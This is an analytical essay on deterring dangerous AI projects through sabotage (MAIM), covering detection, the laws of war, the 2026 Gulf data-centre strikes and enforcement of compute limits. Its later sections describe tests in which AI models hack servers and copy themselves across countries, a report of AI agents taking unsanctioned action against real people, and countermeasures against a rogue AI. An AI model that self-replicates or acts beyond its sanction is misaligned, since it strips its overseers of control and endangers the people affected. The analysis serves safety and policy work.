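If a rival builds superintelligence and loses control of it, every state is in danger. If the rival keeps control, it may gain weapons that put other states at its mercy. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that governments will treat such a project as a threat to their survival in either case and act to disable it. They think the United States and China are already in this position, without any treaty.

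*Superintelligence Strategy* aims above all to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement. Its example is an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person and is copied 10,000 times. Even if progress became only ten times faster overall, a decade of development would take a year, and a country that had been a few months behind could end up years behind.

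Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a saboteur would start with espionage, then move to covert interference, open cyberattacks on a data centre or its power supply, missiles, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of disrupting a project before it succeeds. In an AI Frontiers reply to critics, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja say the threat therefore works even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage. They aim only to hold off destabilising projects for some years until states can verify each other's conduct.

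Some critics doubt that a lead in AI would be decisive. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, estimate that China is about six months behind the United States and note that it could steal a leading model's weights. James Fearon, writing in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. But Patell and Guest, in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), note that a rival might take extreme preventive action even if the advantage it fears is technically impossible. Deterrence through sabotage still works only if rivals can detect a dangerous project, disable it, make a credible threat to do so, and keep the conflict limited.

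### Seeing a dangerous project in time

Large training clusters are hard to hide, and Hendrycks and colleagues consider most AI companies easy to spy on. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), replies that chips and buildings are poor indicators of progress. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, and it owed much to better algorithms, which satellites cannot detect. Arnold adds that progress may come in bursts too quick for spies to report, and that the work is spread over many laboratories. Spying itself can also raise tensions, because a state that steals documents to monitor a rival's project can use them to speed up its own.

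Intelligence agencies could therefore miss a dangerous project or raise the alarm over a harmless one. In Arnold's example, the US government sees China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistakes this for a rush to build superintelligence. False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose an agency watches 20 large projects, one of them dangerous, and flags 90 per cent of dangerous projects and 10 per cent of harmless ones. On average, it would flag 0.9 dangerous projects and 1.9 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of its alarms would be false. These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever dangerous projects are rare.

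The agency also has to know what counts as dangerous. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, doubts that the start of fully automated AI research would work as a red line for triggering sabotage. Rivals might recognise it too late to respond. AI systems will take over the research gradually, and no single step will look like a reason to attack. Even developers can't predict exactly what their next model will be able to do, and they often improve a model considerably after training it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that the early stages of this automation are arguably visible already, because AI coding agents now play a crucial role in building AI. No government has treated that as a reason for sabotage.

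Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months or years, which would leave time to act. They also deny that a threat needs a precise trigger. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the power grid to test them. This answers the demand for precision well, but it doesn't solve the problem of observation, because a laboratory could hand its research over to AI systems without any of the outward signs that a grid failure would produce.

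Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept them. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish conduct it can't detect, and it needs the inspections to detect it. The state could avoid this problem by threatening something else, such as attacks on ordinary data centres, but that would be blackmail on a scale he thinks has no precedent. The problem is probably less serious than he suggests, because both governments already spy on each other and could demand inspections based on partial evidence, though partial evidence also produces false alarms.

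### Disabling it

Hendrycks and colleagues regard defence as hopeless. Nobody can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as building it normally, cost several hundred billion dollars in all, and still leave it open to hackers and disloyal staff. A rival could also interfere during construction.

The main objection is that a damaged project can recover. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and return to a copy saved before it began. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a developer can also rebuild a destroyed data centre or move the work elsewhere. Abecassis has taken part in war games in which American and Chinese teams sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both sides usually slowed down but carried on, and he had not yet seen a game in which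 espionage, cyberattacks or even missiles stopped development. He admits that the sample is small, and the results also depend on the game designers' assumptions.

Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This is a strong objection to trying to destroy a rival's whole AI industry, but a weaker one to interrupting a single training run, because the largest runs still depend on a small number of very big sites. Sabotage might therefore delay the most advanced project by months while barely reducing the country's capacity to start another.

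Hendrycks and Khoja partly accept this. They say MAIM can be useful even against a government determined to build superintelligence, because protecting the project would take money and time away from research. On that view, sabotage succeeds if it slows the race, which it is much more likely to do than to end the danger.

### What Stuxnet achieved

Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage of AI to Stuxnet, the worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. Stuxnet is the best-documented case of one state secretly sabotaging another's strategic technology, but experts still disagree about how much it accomplished.

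UN inspectors' reports show that Iran took about 1,000 centrifuges out of service at Natanz between late 2009 and early 2010. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group led by the former inspector David Albright, concluded that Stuxnet was a plausible cause. Natanz had roughly 8,700 centrifuges at the time, so the loss was about 11 per cent. MIRI gives the same figure for the share of vulnerable machines that Stuxnet probably affected.

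Stuxnet's effect is harder to judge because some of Iran's centrifuges would have failed anyway. The journalist Kim Zetter reported that Iran normally replaced up to a tenth of them each year because they were badly made, so about 870 might have failed within a year without the worm. Normal wear would not explain a loss of 1,000 in a few months, but over a full year, Stuxnet's additional damage could be well below 1,000 centrifuges. Some estimates put the number removed as high as 2,000, which would make the worm's share larger.

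Estimates of the delay vary even more. In 2012 the *New York Times* reported that Obama administration officials believed the wider sabotage campaign had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Sceptics inside and outside the government pointed out that enrichment had recovered. In a 2013 *RUSI Journal* article, Ivanka Barzashka found that Iran's enrichment capacity had grown during the attacks, and argued that the worm may have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses that its engineers then fixed.

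Both sides could be partly right. Natanz produced more enriched uranium in 2010 than in 2009, which rules out a collapse, but it might have produced more still without the Stuxnet worm. Sanctions and poor imported parts were also slowing the programme, and no one can cleanly separate their effects from the worm's. The estimate of a two-year delay came from the governments with the most incentive to believe the operation had worked. A delay of some months seems likely.

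An AI developer might recover faster than Iran did, because Iran had to make new centrifuges, while a developer that notices the damage can go back to a saved copy. Sabotage that destroyed chips would take longer to repair. Abecassis expects even that to only slow a project down, because large projects use different kinds of hardware under different operators, and staff can switch machines off once they see others failing.

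### Making the threat believable

A government deciding whether to ignore a threat of sabotage will compare what it might gain with what it might lose. Suppose it thinks dominance is worth 100 times the cost of the project, and that sabotage would either destroy the project or have no effect. The project is then worth attempting unless sabotage is more than 99 per cent likely to succeed. Now suppose the rival would also inflict damage worth 50 times the project's cost, whether or not the sabotage succeeded. The threat would then deter the government if sabotage were more than 49 per cent likely to succeed.

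This is roughly Abecassis's argument in numbers. Sabotage that can only delay a project is a weak deterrent when the prize is so large, so the saboteur has to add punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. But threats of punishment are more likely to cause a war. Iskander Rehman and his RAND colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, make the related point that a state might as well pursue its project, because giving it up to avoid sabotage means losing the same thing that successful sabotage would take away.

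Real governments are more cautious than this calculation assumes. Abecassis acknowledges that leaders often dislike risk and may not want to spend heavily on something a rival will probably destroy. Hendrycks and Khoja add that states can raise the pressure in stages, which gives a reckless government repeated chances to reconsider. If it refuses all talks and inspections, other states will at least know what kind of government they face.

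Fear of retaliation may also deter a state from carrying out sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney cite the American nuclear policy of 2018, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja use the same kind of American threat to show that vague warnings can deter. If they are right, the threat should also deter China from attacking the power stations that supply American data centres, so their example counts partly against MAIM.

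A state also has to believe that a training run is worth fighting over. At present most governments regard training a model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials come to understand superintelligence. They compare it to nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful. They think policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's apparently harmless activity. But they also point out that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think a state might do so again if it could see a rival's AI improving explosively. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examine what makes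 a war over a rival's AI more or less likely, and Patell and Guest place them among those who consider it least likely.

### Keeping the conflict limited

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest several ways to keep sabotage from leading to war. Governments should agree in advance on what each step of escalation means, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a training run for the start of an invasion. They should put large data centres far from cities and avoid attacking those that only serve ordinary customers. They should also agree not to fortify their sites, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

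States still face pressure to act early. Arnold describes how each side may expect its rival to attack once the rival suspects a breakthrough, and so decide to attack first. Mazarr and his colleagues at RAND warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr adds that a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could probably prevent the attack, which gives its rivals another reason to move early. Rendall and colleagues worry that an AI race would make a war over Taiwan and its chip factories more likely.

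In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without their proposal. This is partly convincing. Governments did not need a theory to attack Osirak or Iran's enrichment plants, and agreed warnings are better than surprise. But a doctrine can also make attacks more likely, because officials may come to see them as normal and each side has a reason to prepare them. Hendrycks and Khoja want sabotage to become more widely accepted, so they can't treat the doctrine as a neutral description.

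Mazarr proposes nearly the opposite policy. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when one country can disarm another. He recommends that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, keep up with each other's progress, and protect their data centres by hiding, hardening and dispersing them. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise recommends making the American AI industry more resilient instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. Resilience would reduce the temptation to strike, but it would also make a dangerous project harder to stop, even for an international body with good reason to do so. The choice between MAIM and resilience therefore depends on whether war or an uncontrolled AI system is the greater danger.

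Patell and Guest consider whether the United States could reassure its rivals that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It might make public commitments or build respect for other countries' sovereignty into its models' instructions. Hendrycks and Khoja assert that states can't trust each other with superintelligence, and Patell and Guest criticise them for not considering whether states could build that trust. They acknowledge that an aggressive government could make the same promises and break them once it was strong enough, and that an honest one could lose the next election. Reassurance becomes more practical if rivals are unsure whether dominance is possible, because a modest increase in trust may then be enough to prevent a war. But it addresses only the fear of domination, and a rival that believed every American promise could still fear that the United States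 would lose control of its own AI.

### The Gulf strikes of March 2026

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). This was the first major military attack on commercial cloud data centres, and it was unrelated to enforcing limits on AI. AWS at first reported only that "objects" had struck a data centre, causing sparks and a fire. Firefighters cut the power, including the backup generators. AWS later confirmed that drones had damaged the buildings and disrupted their power. It said water used to fight the fires had caused further damage.

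AWS also reported that a drone had struck close to one of its facilities in Bahrain and damaged its infrastructure. Iran's Fars news agency, however, said that the Revolutionary Guards had deliberately targeted the site to identify the role of such centres in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. Amazon was in a better position to know where the drone landed, although a near miss is consistent with an attempt to hit the building. The Iranian explanation doesn't name a military system that the attack was supposed to disable, so nobody can check whether it disabled one.

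AWS groups its data centres into zones with separate power supplies, so customers who use several zones can keep running if one fails. The strikes impaired two of the UAE region's three zones, more than some of its basic services could tolerate, including the storage system that many others rely on. Banks, payment companies and the ride-hailing app Careem had outages. Customers' preparations for a fire or power cut in one building did not necessarily cover an attack on several at once.

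AWS advised customers to restore their data from backups and move their work to other regions. Careem did so overnight, according to press reports. Moving was harder for companies without recent backups elsewhere and for those whose regulators require them to keep data inside the country. The length of the interruptions therefore varied widely, depending mostly on what each customer had done beforehand.

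The data centres took far longer to recover than the fastest customers did. On 23 March AWS said that drone activity had disrupted its Bahrain region again. At the end of the month the Revolutionary Guards threatened a list of American technology companies, and on 1 April Bahrain's interior ministry reported a fire at a company's premises after an Iranian attack. The *Financial Times* reported that the attack had damaged Amazon's cloud operations. Amazon waived its UAE customers' charges for March, and at the end of April it still expected repairs to take several months.

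A few cheap drones can evidently put a large commercial data centre out of action for months, which supports Hendrycks and colleagues' claim that such sites are vulnerable. But Careem's quick recovery supports their critics, because the company moved its work elsewhere while the building was in ruins or without power. An AI developer could easily save its weights but would find it harder to find another site for a very large training run. The advice to build in remote places would have helped only partly, because it protects people who live near the site but doesn't stop a bank's customers from losing access to their money when the data centre fails.

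### When a data centre is a lawful target

The laws of war apply once an armed conflict exists, whoever started it and whether or not the first strike was lawful self-defence. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, attackers may target only military objectives. A building is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or disabling it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the treaty, but most of these rules also bind them as customary law. The United States interprets the first condition more broadly than most countries do, to include industries that fund an enemy's war.

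A data centre that runs an army's targeting software meets the first condition. One that only hosts shops and banks normally doesn't, even if its owner also works for the armed forces elsewhere. The Pentagon buys cloud services from Amazon, but that doesn't show that any military work ran in the buildings Iran hit. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target before they strike. If Iran really attacked the Bahrain site to find out what role it played, it struck before verifying the target.

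Many data centres serve both military and civilian users. Most lawyers think that military use can make the whole building a military objective, unless the attacker can separate the military and civilian parts. Civilian use still affects whether an attack is lawful, because an attack is unlawful if the attacker expects it to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The attacker must also take feasible precautions, such as choosing a less destructive weapon or a quieter hour, and warn civilians unless circumstances don't permit it.

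Suppose two countries are at war, and one has a data centre with two halls. The first hall runs patient records and drug orders for 40 hospitals. The second is training a powerful AI model that the enemy fears. Whether the enemy may lawfully attack the second hall depends first on what the model is for. If the army intends to use it to plan operations or attack power grids, the hall is probably a military objective, like an unfinished tank factory. If a company is training it to answer customers' questions, the hall is civilian.

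A civilian model that might escape its developer's control could be far more dangerous than a tank factory, but it contributes nothing to its own side's military action. The data centre that houses it therefore remains a civilian object, and the enemy may not lawfully bomb it. Half of the argument for MAIM rests on the fear of losing control, and the law of targeting does not support that half. An attacker might reply that no general would wait for such a model to escape. That may be a reason to change the law or write a treaty, but the present legal definition of a military objective depends on military action, not on danger in general.

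Even if the model is military, the attacker must expect a definite advantage from the strike, and saved copies of the model reduce that advantage. If the developer keeps the weights in another city and can rent chips there, bombing the data centre may delay the developer by only a few weeks. A strike that is unlikely to succeed is therefore harder to justify legally as well as morally, because the attacker has less advantage to weigh against the harm to civilians.

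That harm includes the technicians in the building, who are usually civilians, and patients who would foreseeably die because doctors lost their records. Most lawyers would not count inconvenience, such as a delayed appointment. The attacker has to consider how long the hospitals could work on paper and whether they have a backup elsewhere. The law gives no formula for weighing patients' lives against military advantage, but a strike that would delay a model by three weeks and shut down 40 hospitals for a month looks excessive, unless the model was about to be used in an attack of comparable gravity.

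The attacker should then try to stop the second hall without harming the first. It might be able to disable only the training cluster, or strike only that hall if it is a separate building. Cutting the site's power would be less destructive than bombing it but would also affect the hospitals. A warning is the most difficult precaution, because any warning long enough to protect the patients would also let the developer save the model. Careem needed a night to move its services, and 40 hospitals would probably need longer, while the developer could copy a terabyte of weights in minutes.

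The defending government should also, as far as feasible, keep hospital systems away from military targets, and it may not use patients to shield a training run. If it does, the attacker must still take harm to the patients into account when deciding whether to strike.

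## Finding and shutting down dispersed computing

A strike, a power cut or a court order can stop one data centre, but many AI projects use several, in different countries and under different owners. How many of them an authority has to shut down depends on what the danger is. A very large training run needs a great deal of computing power, so the authority only has to disable enough of it that the run can't finish in a useful time. If the danger is a finished model that people can copy, one missed copy may be enough for the danger to return.

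### Enough and all

Suppose a project uses 100 equal sites, and the authority has a 95 per cent chance of finding and disabling each one, independently of the others. On average it disables 95. If the sites were jointly training a model, losing 95 of them would leave a twentieth of the computing power, so the run would take about 20 times as long. The 29-day run in the earlier example would take 19 months. There is about a 1 per cent chance that more than ten sites survive, so the authority can be confident of slowing the run at least tenfold.

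Now suppose each site holds a copy of a model that can help its users make a pathogen. As in the earlier example of deleting 50 copies, the authority has to eliminate every copy. With a 95 per cent chance of success at each of 100 sites, its chance of eliminating them all is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent, so the operation almost certainly fails even though it is no worse than before. With 20 sites, the chance is about 36 per cent. To have even odds of eliminating 100 copies, the authority would need a 99.3 per cent chance at each site.

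Real sites are rarely independent or equally easy to find. The authority disables an average of 95 sites in every row of this table, but the other results differ widely.

| Arrangement of the 100 sites | Chance that none survives | Chance that 20 or more survive |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, 95 per cent each | 0.6 per cent | Almost nil |
| Five owners with 20 sites each, 95 per cent per owner | 77 per cent | 23 per cent |
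| One owner, 95 per cent | 95 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 90 easy sites at 99 per cent, ten hard ones at 59 per cent | 0.2 per cent | Almost nil |

Shared ownership makes it much easier to eliminate every copy, because one order can close all of a company's sites. But it also makes a large group of sites more likely to survive together. With five owners, there is a 23 per cent chance that at least one escapes, and the training run then slows by at most a factor of five. Relying on one detection method can have the same effect, because an agency that uses only one kind of satellite image may find every site of a certain design or miss them all.

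The last row shows that an average can mislead. Ten hard sites barely affect a training run, but they make it even less likely that the authority gets every copy.

If the authority made a second sweep with the same independent chance of finding each surviving site, the chance of having eliminated all 100 copies would rise to 78 per cent. That figure is probably too optimistic, because the sites that escaped the first sweep are likely to be the hardest to find. The copies might also multiply between sweeps. If the five survivors grew back to 100, the second sweep would be no more likely to succeed than the first.

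Controlling the hardware a model needs can be easier than finding every copy of the model. A very large model may need dozens of chips to run, so a copy on a stolen drive is harmless until its holder obtains those chips. An authority that controls the large clusters can therefore tolerate a few missing copies, but not if the model runs on a single chip.

### Which sites outsiders can find

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the enforcement of an international agreement to limit AI into three problems. It assumes the agreement sets a compute threshold, an amount of computing power above which a violation becomes possible.

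- Inspectors have to prevent violations at the facilities they monitor. They succeed if no monitored facility breaks the agreement.
- They have to control the supply of new chips. They succeed if all new chips above the threshold go into monitored facilities.
- They have to find hidden capacity. They succeed if they detect all existing chips above the threshold and bring them under monitoring.

These criteria are demanding because none allows exceptions above the threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, nevertheless expect the first two problems to remain manageable as the threshold falls. Inspectors can cut the power to a facility they know about, and governments could track or halt the production of advanced chips because few factories make them. They expect hidden capacity to become unmanageable first. They also reviewed eight proposals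 for international agreements and found that these focused more on monitored facilities than on hidden ones.

The best public figures come from Epoch AI, which, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them, or 78 per cent, to the companies that own them. But Epoch traced only about three million, or 15 per cent of the total, to specific facilities, so inspectors would often know who owns the chips without knowing which building to visit.

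Of the other 4.5 million chips, Epoch attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That number is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, but it isn't evidence that one exists. The 15 per cent figure also understates what a government could find, since Epoch looked only for large sites and used public sources.

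Size matters mainly because large facilities need unusual cooling equipment. The last column of the next table shows how long a site would take to do a run of 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in the MIRI draft treaty, if its chips achieved 40 per cent of their maximum speed.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | What an outsider can see | Time for 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chiller plants, which are rare on a building of this size | 3 days |
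| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 289 days |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can still find most facilities of about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding them, but that detection gets much harder below that size. Smaller facilities are also harder to identify from electricity records. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough for an agency to examine each one. Between 10,000 and 30,000 exceed 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as the smallest of these.

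Outsiders can reliably find facilities with about 10,000 H100-equivalents. That is good enough to enforce a limit on the largest training runs, because a site that size would need more than nine months for a run of 10^26 FLOP, and a smaller one would need longer. But it isn't good enough to enforce the MIRI draft's limits. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents could break the draft's ceiling in a month, and the draft's monitoring limit is 16 H100-equivalents, over 600 times smaller than the facilities outsiders can reliably find. Members would have to rely on honest declarations, sales records and informants to find these smaller sites.

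The figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents comes from a single study. Joshua Clymer's software for finding data centres in satellite images recognised every one above 10 megawatts in his sample. It missed all the smaller ones, but there were only four. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the study shows what is possible at 10,000 H100-equivalents but doesn't establish the smallest detectable facility, and that intelligence agencies may do better. However, a site is harder to find if its owner conceals it. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden facilities of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, a range they describe as very uncertain, although they think the larger ones would be difficult to hide.

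Their analysis stops once somebody has detected a violation. It doesn't cover what should happen next, what response would deter others, or the legal and commercial obstacles. This is a large omission, because knowing where a data centre is doesn't give a foreign government any power over it. If an authority could find 95 per cent of the 100 sites, but the host governments agreed to close only 80 per cent of those it found, 24 sites would survive on average. The training run would then take about four times as long, rather than the 20 times as long it would take if every detected site were closed.

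### Falling requirements and distant sites

The smallest computing site that enforcers need to find is probably shrinking. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At that rate, a model that needs 10,000 chips today would need 1,000 in a little over two years. Satellites usually reveal a facility with 10,000 chips but usually miss one with 1,000. However, Epoch measured how well models predict text, and the computing power needed for dangerous abilities may not fall at the same pace.

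A more recent example concerns the hardware needed to run a model. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, tested whether AI models could break into a server and set up a working copy of a model there. A 122-billion-weight version of Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, needed two H100 chips and succeeded in 19 per cent of the attempts it didn't refuse. A newer version with 27 billion weights ran on one chip of an older type and succeeded in 33 per cent. Each figure comes from fewer than 50 attempts, so chance may explain part of the difference, but the smaller model was clearly not much worse.

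Developers can also train one model across several sites that are far apart. The chips in a training run normally exchange their results after every step, which requires very fast connections. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, in which each group of chips works alone for hundreds of steps before sharing its results. With eight groups, the method performed as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. Google also trained the largest of its first Gemini models across several of its data centres, using its fast private network.

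Training runs over ordinary internet connections have been much smaller. In November 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect finished INTELLECT-1, a model with ten billion weights trained on up to 14 groups of chips across three continents. The run took roughly 6 × 10^22 FLOP, about a seventeenth of the MIRI draft's ceiling. In May 2025 another start-up, Nous Research, began training a model four times as large in the same way. These projects show that the method works, but not that it would work for a run of 10^26 FLOP.

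Spreading a large training run across many sites makes each site harder to find, but it doesn't reduce the total computing power the run needs, and it usually wastes some. An authority that closes most of the sites still slows the run. The sites also have to keep exchanging data, so investigators who find one may be able to trace others. The decline in the computing power needed for training is a more serious trend than dispersal, because a single small site may eventually be enough for the whole run.

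### Whether AI systems can copy themselves

A rogue AI that could copy itself to new machines would add sites while the authority was closing others. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that success rates in its tests of the necessary skills rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. But the tests cover separate tasks, such as obtaining computing power, rather than the whole process. AISI says that a model that can't do every task probably can't replicate on its own, but that success on all of them wouldn't prove that it could. AISI has seen improvement only in "controlled, simplified environments".

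Air and colleagues, working for the research group Palisade, went further and tested the whole process. In each attempt, a model had to find a weakness in a web application, take over the server, transfer the files and start a copy that answered requests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, did best, succeeding in 81 per cent of the attempts it didn't refuse. Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier, succeeded in 6 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33 per cent, and GPT-5 in none.

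The Claude and GPT models' weights stay on their developers' servers, so the researchers had these models copy Qwen's weights instead. Only the Qwen models copied their own. The results for Claude and GPT measure how well they can install a copy once they have the files, but a rogue version would first have to steal its own weights.

The success rates are also higher because they exclude refusals. GPT-5.4 refused 46 of its 82 attempts. Counting refusals as failures lowers its success rate to 15 per cent and the larger Qwen model's to 7 per cent. These lower rates are somewhat reassuring for a closed model whose developer can maintain its safeguards, but much less so for a model whose weights are public.

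In another experiment, Air and colleagues started the smaller Qwen model on a machine in Canada with one set of instructions. It copied itself to a server in the United States, and successive copies then spread to Finland and India, using a different weakness each time. The three steps took two hours and 41 minutes without human intervention. The larger Qwen model was less reliable in a similar chain, where its success rate fell to 9 per cent at the second step and 6 per cent at the third.

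Self-replication would be much harder on the real internet. Air and colleagues built each target with one easy weakness and no defences such as intrusion detection. They stored login details where few real websites would keep them, told the model which server to attack, and gave every server suitable chips, which most servers on the internet lack. They did not test how hard it is to find machines that are powerful enough, reachable and vulnerable, which they think is probably the main obstacle to self-replication outside the laboratory. However, they did not tune the Qwen models for the task, so a determined person might get better results.

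Models that can replicate themselves won't necessarily do so without being told to. The models in these experiments were following instructions, and Air and colleagues note that AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations. However, AISI disclosed in 2026 that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI's summary doesn't mention any copying, but the incident weakens the assumption that the effects of a test stay contained.

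If self-replication worked outside the laboratory, an authority would have little time between sweeps. Each copy in the Palisade tests took 30 to 60 minutes. Five surviving copies that doubled every hour would number 100 again in less than five hours, if every attempt succeeded and there were enough vulnerable machines. But organisations typically take ten days to notice an intruder, according to a finding by the security company Mandiant that Air and colleagues cite. The number of suitable machines would soon limit the growth, so the first few hours would matter most.

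### Global measures against a rogue AI

If a dangerous AI had already spread around the world, closing sites one at a time might be too slow. The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three measures the United States might be able to take quickly and alone: electromagnetic pulses, an internet shutdown, and AI tools used against the rogue system. It considers only an AI that threatens imminent catastrophe, since nothing less could justify the damage these measures would cause.

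A nuclear explosion high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse that can destroy electronics below, but its strongest effects cover only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at more than 75 per cent of peak strength would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150.

Vermeer identifies four assumptions behind this option. The electromagnetic pulse would have to do enough damage to the equipment the AI depends on, which is highly uncertain because buildings provide shielding; a windowless building with metal siding, for example, cuts the field tenfold. The United States would also need enough suitable weapons and ways to deliver them. The attack would have to harm the AI more than it harmed people's ability to fight back, even though it might cripple their power grids and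 communications. Finally, other nuclear powers would have to refrain from retaliating against what would look exactly like a first strike. He thinks it extremely unlikely that all four would hold.

An internet shutdown would try to stop the AI from spreading further or coordinating its copies. Vermeer considers three methods, each with its own assumptions:

- The government could make the largest network companies stop announcing the routes that traffic uses. It would need control of nearly all these companies at once, including foreign ones, and the AI would have to be unable to find other routes.
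- It could shut down the root servers of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that operate them have headquarters in US territory, which makes this more practical. But the AI would have to depend on names, and the records that other computers store would have to run out, which takes about a day for most lookups.
- It could physically disconnect undersea cables and the exchanges where networks meet. Disabling the 10 or 20 busiest exchanges and some key cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but there are more than 1,000 exchanges, and private and satellite links would remain.

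None of these methods would remove the AI from the machines it already occupied. They would be most useful for stopping the surviving copies from multiplying between sweeps. But the people conducting the sweeps, along with hospitals, banks and power companies, would then have to work without the internet.

The AI tools in Vermeer's third option come in two forms. "Digital vermin" would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. "Hunter/killer AI" would look for the rogue AI and delete it. Both would need advanced hacking skills. The vermin would have to adapt quickly enough to compete with the rogue AI, while the hunter would have to defeat it and still obey people. Vermeer suspects that the hunter's two requirements conflict, because a tightly controlled AI might lose to an uncontrolled one. The hunter would have one advantage, since its makers could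 give it whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power.

Vermeer concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable. He thinks AI tools have the best chance of the three, but they remain highly speculative. He therefore puts more weight on prevention and on planning with other countries before a crisis. He excluded local measures, such as cutting the power to data centres, from the study, though he thinks they would probably be an important part of any response.

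Much of his case depends on how capable the rogue AI is. Shutting down the root servers might stop a cruder system that needed website names to find new targets. But such a system would also be less dangerous, and governments would probably have less destructive ways to deal with it. The global options are morally justified only against a more capable AI, which is also more likely to survive them.

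### When nobody knows who is attacking

A government also has to recognise that it faces a rogue AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that RAND began in spring 2025, in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody could say who was behind it.

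If the attacker was China, the participants favoured a forceful response that would also discourage Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before the AI could spread. They could hardly do both, so their doubts about who was attacking kept them from committing to either.

Despite these doubts, the participants identified "no-regret" steps that made sense whoever was responsible, including strengthening defences for critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. Isolating a data centre is also one of the few steps that would help with both kinds of dispersed target, since it takes away computing power and keeps copies from leaving.

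The second half of each exercise was set a week later. Participants learned that AI agents had carried out the attack and had since spread through computer systems worldwide. Many thought an effective response might by then be nearly impossible. Smith and colleagues wrote this rapid spread into the scenario, so the exercises are evidence of how officials might reason but provide little evidence of how fast a real AI would spread. They still suggest that investigators who can quickly identify the source of an attack would be more useful than another way to shut systems down.

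### What an assessor can see afterwards

After a shutdown aimed at a large training run, an assessor can check most of what matters. She can count the disabled chips, use electricity records to see whether the known sites are still running, and ask cloud companies whether the developer has rented replacements. A hidden site might be continuing the work, but it would have to be large to make much progress, and large sites are the easiest to find.

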